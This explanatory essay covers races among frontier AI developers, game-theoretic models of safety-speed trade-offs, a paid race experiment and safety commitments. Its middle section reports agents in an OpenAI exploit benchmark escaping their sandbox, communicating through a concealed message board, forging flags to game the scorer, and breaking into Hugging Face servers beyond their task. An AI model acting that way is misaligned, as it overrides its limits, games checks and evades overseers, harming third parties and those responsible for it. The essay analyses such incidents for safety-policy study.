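# Can non-technical AI safety work reduce catastrophic risk? Races, slowdowns and lobbying among frontier AI developers

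## What is non-technical AI safety work, and how could it reduce risk?

Non-technical AI safety work is the effort to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence through law, agreements, company policy or public pressure, rather than through research on the AI systems themselves. People doing this work draft bills, negotiate terms between companies, campaign, or write internal rules on when a company may train its next model. Much of it concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Some people doubt its value because they think only technical progress can make these systems safe, and others because they think there is no great catastrophe to prevent.

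In this debate, catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control over AI. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) divide this range into catastrophic risks, which affect about a tenth of the world's population but leave room for recovery, and existential risks, after which humanity could never regain its full potential. They also distinguish misuse, in which a person sets out to do harm, for instance by having a model help design a pathogen, from misalignment, in which the system itself pursues an outcome that nobody intended. They say competition between developers amplifies both because it pushes companies to release systems before testing them properly.

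Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Some researchers look for reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended, and try to close the loopholes that allow it. Others monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI promised in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) to devote significantly more computing power to this monitoring. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing by examining its internals.

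A prominent non-technical example is the embedded evaluator, an independent assessor whose access inside a company is close to that of an employee. In a guide for companies considering such arrangements, the law firm Holland & Knight cites bank supervisors who work inside large banks as a precedent. The firm also describes capability checkpoints, which require a model that reaches a stated ability, such as breaking into software unaided at a certain rate, to pass stated alignment tests before its developer may train it further or release it. Laws that require developers to assess a model's risks are another example. Technical and non-technical work can overlap, since an embedded evaluator may run experiments, which is technical work, but gets access to the company through an agreement or a law.

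### Four routes to lower risk

A statute or an agreement can make AI models safer only by changing how companies build them or which companies build them. It could do this by gaining time, raising the share of effort that goes to safety, getting every developer to adopt known safeguards, or changing who builds the most capable systems. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes elements of all four in its case for slowing down. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he competes in the race he wants to slow.

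In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a model) for its next model from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would want to copy). Such a delay can lower risk only if people use it to work on problems where a few weeks or months can make a difference, no rival that kept going creates the same danger on schedule, and the developer doesn't later make up the time by training faster. Developers that want to delay together also face a legal obstacle. Holland & Knight warn that a US court could treat their agreement as a pact among competitors to restrict output.

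A developer can devote a larger share of its effort to safety without any delay. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). This works if alignment research has problems ready for them to work on. Someone who is good at making training runs faster may not be good at finding out whether a model deceives its users. The developer also has to maintain the new allocation when a rival releases a better model.

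Safeguards need to spread because a precaution taken by only the most careful company does not reduce the risk from the others. Amodei calls their voluntary spread the "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that rivals can adopt them, and he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. He reports that those companies then take an interest "almost without fail", though the evidence is his own recollection. A law could instead require companies to adopt safeguards. Either approach needs a safeguard that works, a way for outsiders to check that companies use it, and pressure that reaches the least careful developer. That last condition is hard to meet for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

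Efforts to change who builds the most capable systems are based on the view that some builders are more dangerous than others. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, which could use AI for repression or to shift the balance of power. For this to lower risk, the favoured builder must actually be more careful, and efforts to keep it ahead must not speed up the whole field. Amodei thinks a leading company can do more to pull others towards good practice, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Keeping a developer ahead also conflicts with buying time, because a developer that slows down alone loses some of its lead.

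### The race in late 2026

How much a developer can slow down without falling behind depends on how close its competitors are. A race here means a contest in which each developer gains by reaching a capability before its rivals. Researchers have built formal models of how such races can lead developers to cut corners. The main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Their Chinese counterparts include Moonshot AI, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi, most of which publish open-weight models.

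The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led it with 65 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between.

US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to an essay by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lag by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this figure probably understates the American lead, because Epoch dates models by public release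 and American companies often keep their best ones in-house for months. The article suggests adding two months.

Estimates of the lag are shorter for open-weight models. Mozilla put it at three to six months in September, and Tom's Hardware suggests that tighter export rules and new defences against distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs) could lengthen the Chinese lag to nine months. According to a Japanese-language summary, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who works on language models, finds a lag of two to six months for most releases. In his data, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of a Claude model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier.

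*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gives a different impression, putting the performance gap at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. Such percentages depend heavily on the scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails Claude Fable 5.2 by 28 percent on the current Artificial Analysis index, but by only 8 percent on the early version that Raschka still uses to compare models across years. Lags in months are easier to interpret. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, despite constant talk of their catching up.

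The sums involved make even a few months valuable. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record, according to an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. In January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

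### Why the question became pressing

Two developments in 2026 brought a subject discussed at conferences to the attention of company leaders, and by September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were calling for a slower pace. First, AI had begun to do part of the work of AI research. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI, WSOC-TV reported. Safety work will fall behind if it does not speed up equally, even if nobody cuts it.

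The other was the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". OpenAI had left off the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full capabilities. Each agent (a copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a task) ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents could install software packages through Artifactory, a package store OpenAI hosted internally. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible because of faults in the benchmark.

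The trouble had started two months earlier. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first message between agents, a request left in Artifactory for a missing file, to 12 May. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and at about that time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI discovered that someone or something had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI shut out the agents and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as a series of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

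The agents had built a new message board by 8 July, using folder names to hold the messages. Over the following days, roughly 1,200 of them used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Within hours they had worked out how to forge any flag, but they kept going because they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the forged flags would have passed.

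On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset built to make a Hugging Face server disclose its secrets, and others copied the method and then ran commands on the company's machines. About 700 agents joined the attack, and METR found that some did so even though their written reasoning described it as outside their task. By 13 July agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-equivalent access to a cluster of machines. Over the following week they also broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

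Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, attributes roughly 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on what drove the activity. OpenAI calls the agents' attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver, whereas METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR's three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, relied on often-unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts, and had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR states that it flagged every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

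OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The harm was nowhere near catastrophic, but several failures were organisational, and better alignment research alone would not have fixed them. One team had seen the message board in May, yet the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance. OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails on its public products, which it did not run on its own tests, would have detected the behaviour as unsafe.

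### The case that catastrophic risk is overstated

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise behind much of this work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to be powerful but to change the world slowly, because organisations adopt a new tool only as fast as they learn to rely on it. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative because, they argue, a system that pursued its goals recklessly would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They also think that restricting who may build advanced AI would concentrate power and make society more fragile, and would rather strengthen society's defences against whatever goes wrong.

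The July break-in fits poorly with part of that argument. Nobody had adopted the internal model or trusted it with anything, and OpenAI was only measuring it, yet the agents still reached another company's production servers. The outcome fits the rest of their view better, because the damage was limited and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

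## Why would developers who fear a catastrophe still race?

The company heads who called for a slower pace in September 2026 all kept their companies in the race, which isn't necessarily hypocritical. Since 2013, researchers have built models in which every developer knows the danger and would prefer a careful process, but hurries anyway because slowing down would lose it the lead and remove only part of the danger. The models give different answers on whether a greater danger would make developers more careful, mostly because of a few assumptions that a reader can compare with the real industry.

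### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents one of the earliest of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the disaster leaves every team with nothing.

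The model also includes a penalty for losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity and write as e. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of the others. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader chooses safety level s. If the follower stays behind, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI works, which averages (1 − e)s. It could instead cut its own safety to just below s − D, which would give it the higher score. It would then win, with an AI that works with probability s − D. Overtaking pays if

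s − D > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > D/e.

The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as D/e without tempting the follower to overtake. A lower level would only reduce the leader's chance of success, so it chooses exactly D/e, or full safety if D/e is more than 1.

With a lead of D = 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 if losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1), and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. If losing is only a fifth as bad (e = 0.2), the leader chooses 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. In the second case, the expected payoffs are 0.5 for the leader and 0.4 for the follower. These would double to 1 and 0.8 if the leader could finish with full safety. But the follower could then cut its own safety to just under 0.9, win, and raise its expected payoff from 0.8 to almost 0.9. Both teams would prefer the safer outcome, but neither can rely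 on the other not to cut safety to win.

More teams usually increase the risk. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, which is high when skill matters more than corner-cutting. With a maximum of 2 and e = 1, their formulas give a risk of 42 percent for two teams that know each other's capabilities, and 67 percent for five such teams.

Information about capabilities also raises the risk. In the same two-team example, the risk is zero if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own. It is 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that can see a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows nothing has to choose one level of precaution for every situation it might be in. However, more teams and more information don't always increase the risk. When teams know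 only their own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely, so a larger field can be safer if capability matters a lot. When capability matters little and teams don't much mind losing, the risk can also be lower if they know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own.

Since the leader's safety is D/e, making losing less painful makes the winner more careful. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a pledge to the model under which the winner gives a share of its profits to good causes that the losers also value. If every team pledges half the prize, and regards the donations as a fifth as bad as a disaster, losing becomes in effect 44 percent less bad. With D = 0.1 and e = 1, the leader's safety then rises from 0.1 to 0.18, which still leaves an 82 percent risk of disaster.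 A pledge of the whole prize would bring full safety. Bova and colleagues found that companies gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. They acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to ignore its pledge.

Corner-cutting can also spread by imitation, even if no developer calculates an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Unsafe developers don't spend on precautions and, in the main example, work 1.5 times as fast, but they risk a setback that wipes out their earnings.

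In a short race for a large final prize, developers who are all unsafe collect prizes 1.5 times as fast as developers who are all safe, but lose a fraction p of them to setbacks. Universal safety is therefore better once p exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 percent. But safe behaviour doesn't spread by imitation until p exceeds 78 percent, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one loses the whole prize. Han and colleagues call the range between these thresholds a dilemma zone and think regulation would help there. Adding developers that start out safe and then copy their opponent doesn't solve the problem in a short race. In a long race, where income along the way outweighs a distant prize, safe strategies can win at moderate levels of risk.

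Han and colleagues consider regulation harmful when the risk is below 33 percent, since it would slow developers that do better by taking the risk. That conclusion depends on their measure of social welfare, which is the average payoff of the developers in the race and so leaves out harm to bystanders. They report that the thresholds stay the same when all the developers in the race share the damage.

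### The price of one more month

In these models, a developer chooses how careful to be, and that choice determines its speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, instead holds safety effort fixed and has each developer choose how fast to go. Gan calculates how much faster competitors move than they would under one rule that bound them all.

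The inputs are scenario assumptions, not estimates. Gan takes several from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The example has three frontier developers, a dangerous period that lasts 18 months at full speed, and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at that speed. He assumes most of the other inputs and fits the remainder so that the scenario comes out as intended. The results show what follows if the world resembles the scenario, so the percentages are not forecasts.

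The dangerous period, which Gan calls the takeoff period, starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Computing power doubles every six months regardless of what anyone decides. Research also gets easier as the models improve, so at full speed the second half of the progress takes only about the last three months.

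Gan's hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not occurred yet, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S).

F is the capability level. The first term, h(F), is the danger from models of that capability, and it accumulates for as long as they are in use. The second term is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, so it grows with the pace of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. In the baseline, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level by about 0.36. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

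Developers who slow down reach each capability level with more safety knowledge but spend longer there. Delay therefore reduces risk only if people learn enough during it. If Gan sets safety learning to zero, delay only adds danger, and developers would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

The developers also compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves their odds of winning it. If one of three developers arrives a year before the other two, it has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three arrive together. Arriving first doesn't guarantee the prize, because customers can switch to a later model. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys what all of them stood to gain.

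Gan defines the hurdle as the amount of total hazard that one more month of delay must remove to be worth accepting. If a common rule delays every developer by a month, nobody's chance of winning the prize changes. The only loss comes from waiting longer for the money, which he sets at 0.25 percent a month, so the industry accepts the delay if it lowers total hazard by at least that much.

A developer in a three-way race that slows down alone for a month loses the same 0.25 percent, plus 2.5 percent because its odds of winning fall. Its restraint reduces only the hazard from its own models, which is a third of the industry's total. For the month to be worth 2.75 percent to that developer, the same slowdown across the industry would have to remove three times as much, about 8.3 percent. That is 33 times the threshold for a slowdown shared by all developers.

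Early months of delay remove a lot of hazard, and later months remove less. Racing developers stop slowing down when another month is worth 8.3 percent, while an industry under a common rule continues until it is worth only 0.25 percent. Gan reports these outcomes:

| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
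| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three developers, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 69 months reflect only the companies' self-interest, because Gan's common rule maximises what the developers jointly expect to earn and ignores losses to everyone else. A rule that also counted those losses would put more weight on avoiding catastrophe.

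Progress is possible at a research share of 0.06 percent because computing power doubles eleven and a half times in 69 months. By the end, 0.06 percent of it is more than all the computing power the developers had at the start. This growth is one of the weaker parts of the scenario, because someone must keep paying for data centres at the same exponential rate for almost six years while the AI models hardly improve for most of that time. Gan lists the fixed growth of computing power among the model's limits.

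Each extra developer raises the hurdle, from 5.0 percent a month with two developers to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. With four, they put everything except the fixed 5 percent for safety into capability research. The hurdle rises because each developer has one more rival to take the prize from and accounts for a smaller share of the hazard. In this version of the model, the number of developers doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. In another version, each additional developer adds its own hazard. Developers may then race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still increases in all the cases Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

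If one of the three developers alone slows to the coordinated level of 0.06 percent, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. A milder restriction to 10 percent lowers the risk to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three adopted it. Rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down a little if the prize is large compared with what each developer would have anyway, and by speeding up if it is smaller. A pledge by all three would not last without enforcement, because at the coordinated pace each could gain by speeding up again. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary commitment to safety audits that sets no limit on speed, so it does not change the racing hurdle.

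In Gan's model, better safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, but developers offset part of the gain by racing faster. If each month of safety research produces 25 percent more knowledge, the risk at the old pace falls from 75 to 63 percent. But the developers respond to the lower danger by raising the share they put into capability research from 50 to 61 percent, which brings the risk back up to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26 to 34 percent of the gain. Developers also race faster when they have to devote more computing power to safety. If every developer had to devote 25 percent of their computing power to safety instead of 5, they would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would be 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

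Contrary to the usual worry about open models, in Gan's model, if every developer published all its capability findings immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace without any rule requiring it. Nobody could get ahead, and each developer would bear the full hazard its research added. Gan offers this as an ideal case. Real open releases are very different because developers publish late and keep much of their research private. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, also read what these developers publish.

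The choice of remedy depends partly on whether the prize or the shared hazard does more to drive the race. The risk falls to 12 percent if the prize no longer depends on speed, and to 33 percent if each developer counts all the hazard its own research adds. Neither force alone produces anything close to the full race, because a developer that counts only a third of the danger gives every private gain from speed three times as much weight relative to the danger. When the effect of removing each force is averaged over both orders of removal, competition for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule.

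Gan found that the contest's share depends on the starting risk. When he refitted the model to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, that share dropped to 44 percent and the racing hurdle to 1.7 percent a month. The common rule then lowered the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent. Part of the contest's importance is also built into the model, since he chose how much a head start matters so that three developers would put exactly half their computing power into research. Below a starting risk of about 11.8 percent, no value for the contest produces that split, because impatience and the shared hazard alone lead developers to put more than half into research. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent, although those figures don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

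### Does a bigger catastrophe deter anyone?

In Gan's model, developers still weigh the danger they add, though they count only a third of it. David Tan, a finance researcher, reached a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), first posted in December 2025. He finds that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when a racing player deploys. He models two states but expects the result to hold with more players, including companies.

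Suppose an advanced AI is worth V if it works, works with probability π, and costs I to deploy. If it fails, the catastrophe costs each player C. In the simplest version the winner takes everything. The player that deploys first can expect πV − (1 − π)C − I. The other gets none of the benefit but suffers the same catastrophe, so it can expect −(1 − π)C. Deploying first is better when

πV − (1 − π)C − I > −(1 − π)C.

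The catastrophe term is the same on both sides and cancels, leaving V > I/π. A player that deployed only when its total expected payoff was positive would wait until V exceeded (I + (1 − π)C)/π. When V is between these two thresholds, players deploy even though their expected payoff is negative. Tan calls this range the suicide region.

With I = 1 and π = 0.5, players race to deploy once the AI is worth more than 2. If the catastrophe causes a loss of 10, deployment has a positive expected value only above 12, so the suicide region runs from 2 to 12. If the loss is 100, the region runs from 2 to 102, because a worse catastrophe raises the value at which deployment is worthwhile but doesn't change the value at which players start to race.

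Fear of a catastrophe can even increase the incentive to race. Suppose a player thinks its own AI would work with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5. By its own estimate, going first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 0.5 to 0.4, which is worth 10 to the player if C = 100. Since the deployment cost is only 1, it would deploy even an AI with no commercial value to stop the rival from going first. Tan calls this a saviour premium, and gives Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as examples of leaders who justify competing on these grounds. Each may sincerely believe that his company is the safest, though at most one of them can be right.

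In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia get nearly the opposite result. In their model, two companies can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to a full race. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate g, between 0 and the companies' top speed of 1, as alignment research and institutions improve. There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, both companies face a hazard that may grow with its distance above. A company's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at the smaller rate β with its rival's.

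The two developers can race forever or pace themselves by advancing together along the safety threshold. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold exactly as bad as the real one.

If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing together is more profitable than pacing together, even after accounting for possible disaster, and no agreement to pace forever can last. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a company that is ahead would rather stay at the safety threshold for a while, even against a rival that never slows down. The reduction in danger is worth more to it than the lost lead. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

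Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. A leader facing a rival that always races gets 0.3448 per unit of its current profits by racing too, and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up, so it races. Two companies that start level on the threshold would get 0.4 each if both paced. Expecting each other to race is enough to make them miss out on this, even if neither is altruistic or ignorant.

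High risk doesn't guarantee restraint even here. A leader already far above the safety threshold keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth and continued danger. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, whereas in Gan's model developers respond to better safety research by speeding up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, companies can see and respond to each other's moves, and a faster-rising threshold lets them grow more quickly without danger, so they have less to gain from racing.

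Tan reaches a different conclusion because he assumes that if a player waits, the rival deploys anyway, at the same moment and with the same chance of catastrophe, so a player's own decision has no effect on the danger. In Gan's model, a developer's own decision controls a third of the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the leading company sets the danger for both and can reduce it by slowing down until the other catches up. Their model gives the same result as Tan's when the assumptions coincide. If two companies are exactly level and one will race whatever happens, the other achieves nothing by slowing down, because the racing company determines the danger.

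Two other assumptions matter. Tan treats deployment as a single irreversible act that settles the contest, so neither side can respond to the other's restraint or punish it for rushing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies adjust their speed continuously, and each can hold back only if the other does. In Tan's model, the loser also gets almost nothing, while in Fudenberg and Koh's the company that is behind still earns profits and can catch up.

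Tan acknowledges that much depends on what happens if a developer doesn't deploy. In a nuclear standoff, he notes, waiting preserves the peace, so the harm a war would cause does deter a first strike. He also cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two players decide whether to race at all, and mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that his own model describes a race already under way.

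Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem more realistic for ordinary competition between companies in late 2026. Developers release a new model every few months, the leading American developers are rarely far apart, and none has yet won everything by being first. Anthropic's pretraining delay would also be hard to explain if a developer's restraint could never make a difference. Tan's assumptions would become more plausible if developers came to believe that the first to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that do the same, would gain a permanent lead.

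Tan proposes two ways to eliminate the suicide region. First, a regulator could require the deploying player to put up money that it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To match what a planner would choose for both players together, that sum would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe. Tan admits that nobody could pay this much, but a smaller sum would still help. Second, the players could share the prize, much as Bova and colleagues propose. With I = 1, π = 0.5 and C = 10, the loser would need to receive about 45 percent of it.

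### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate case, where racing and pacing are both possible, depends on each company noticing quickly if the other stops pacing. They therefore add a fixed delay between when a company finishes a model internally and when it deploys it. Until deployment, the rival cannot see the model, and the model produces neither profit nor danger.

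Each company paces until it sees evidence that its rival isn't pacing, and then races. A company that secretly speeds up will eventually set off a race, but by then it has a lead that its rival can't close, since neither can go faster than full speed. A longer delay in detecting this makes the lead larger and cheating more attractive. At intermediate risk, pacing is sustainable only if the delay is below a certain limit. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that this limit is zero at the lower cutoff and grows without bound as risk approaches the upper one. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay, though two companies that expect each other to race may still race.

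Such delays exist because American companies often hold their best models back for months, as ChinaTalk noted. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding evaluators from an organisation such as METR as one way to shorten the delay, because a company that expects to be discovered quickly has less to gain by breaking away.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, which is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's result. In Armstrong's model, teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to one another afterwards, so a leader can use information about its rival only to work out how many precautions it can take without losing its lead. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use the same information to enforce restraint. Tan expects both effects at different times. Reliable monitoring would reduce the pressure to race while everyone can see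 that no rival is close to deploying, but a player that learned its rival was about to finish might rush out an unsafe system first.

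## Has competition reduced safety work at frontier developers?

Models of AI races assume that a developer under pressure will give up some safety for speed. This is hard to check at real companies, because they publish little about their safety spending and nobody can observe the same company with and without rivals. Researchers have instead run artificial races with paid participants and studied how companies' promises and practices change.

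### A race between paid players

Han, who worked on the simulations in *To regulate or not*, later tested a similar race on real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. When it ended, the player who was ahead won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the points.

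Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which would wipe out their earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, reaching a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, if they had chosen it in every round.

With a maximum of 60 percent, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 27. With a maximum of 90 percent, the second figure drops to about 7. But a player who always chooses Safe against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe loses the race and can expect 5.4 points. So even at 90 percent, a player facing an Unsafe opponent does slightly better by also choosing Unsafe. As in Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate case, a player's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

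Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected players' choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often they chose Unsafe. Instead, players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and their gambling choices did not predict how often they did so.

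Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. Its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than the other groups in a simple comparison. However, they played later, and 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference is not significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

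The finding in the paper's title is exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for it after seeing the data. In regressions covering 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of doing so were about 2.3 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. Some of this association may reflect pairs that were aggressive from the start. In the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the association is weaker and just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

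The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result is barely significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated association is slightly negative. The title therefore claims more than the data support, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as causal.

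The experiment can't show whether competition itself makes people less careful, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group of players who developed the technology alone. A setback also affected only the player who had it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm people outside the race. And someone deciding alone within two minutes, for a prize of £2, is a poor stand-in for a company with a board, lawyers and employees who may object.

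The game can test how people behave under the incentives that the models describe. The result gives some support to simulations in which unsafe behaviour spreads from one developer to another. It also suggests that raising an already large private penalty may do little to make competitors careful. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, funded Han's part of the research.

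### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' written safety commitments are more direct evidence, because companies revise them and often explain why. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first framework of its kind, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The policy set capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability that a model may not pass until stated safeguards are in place. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

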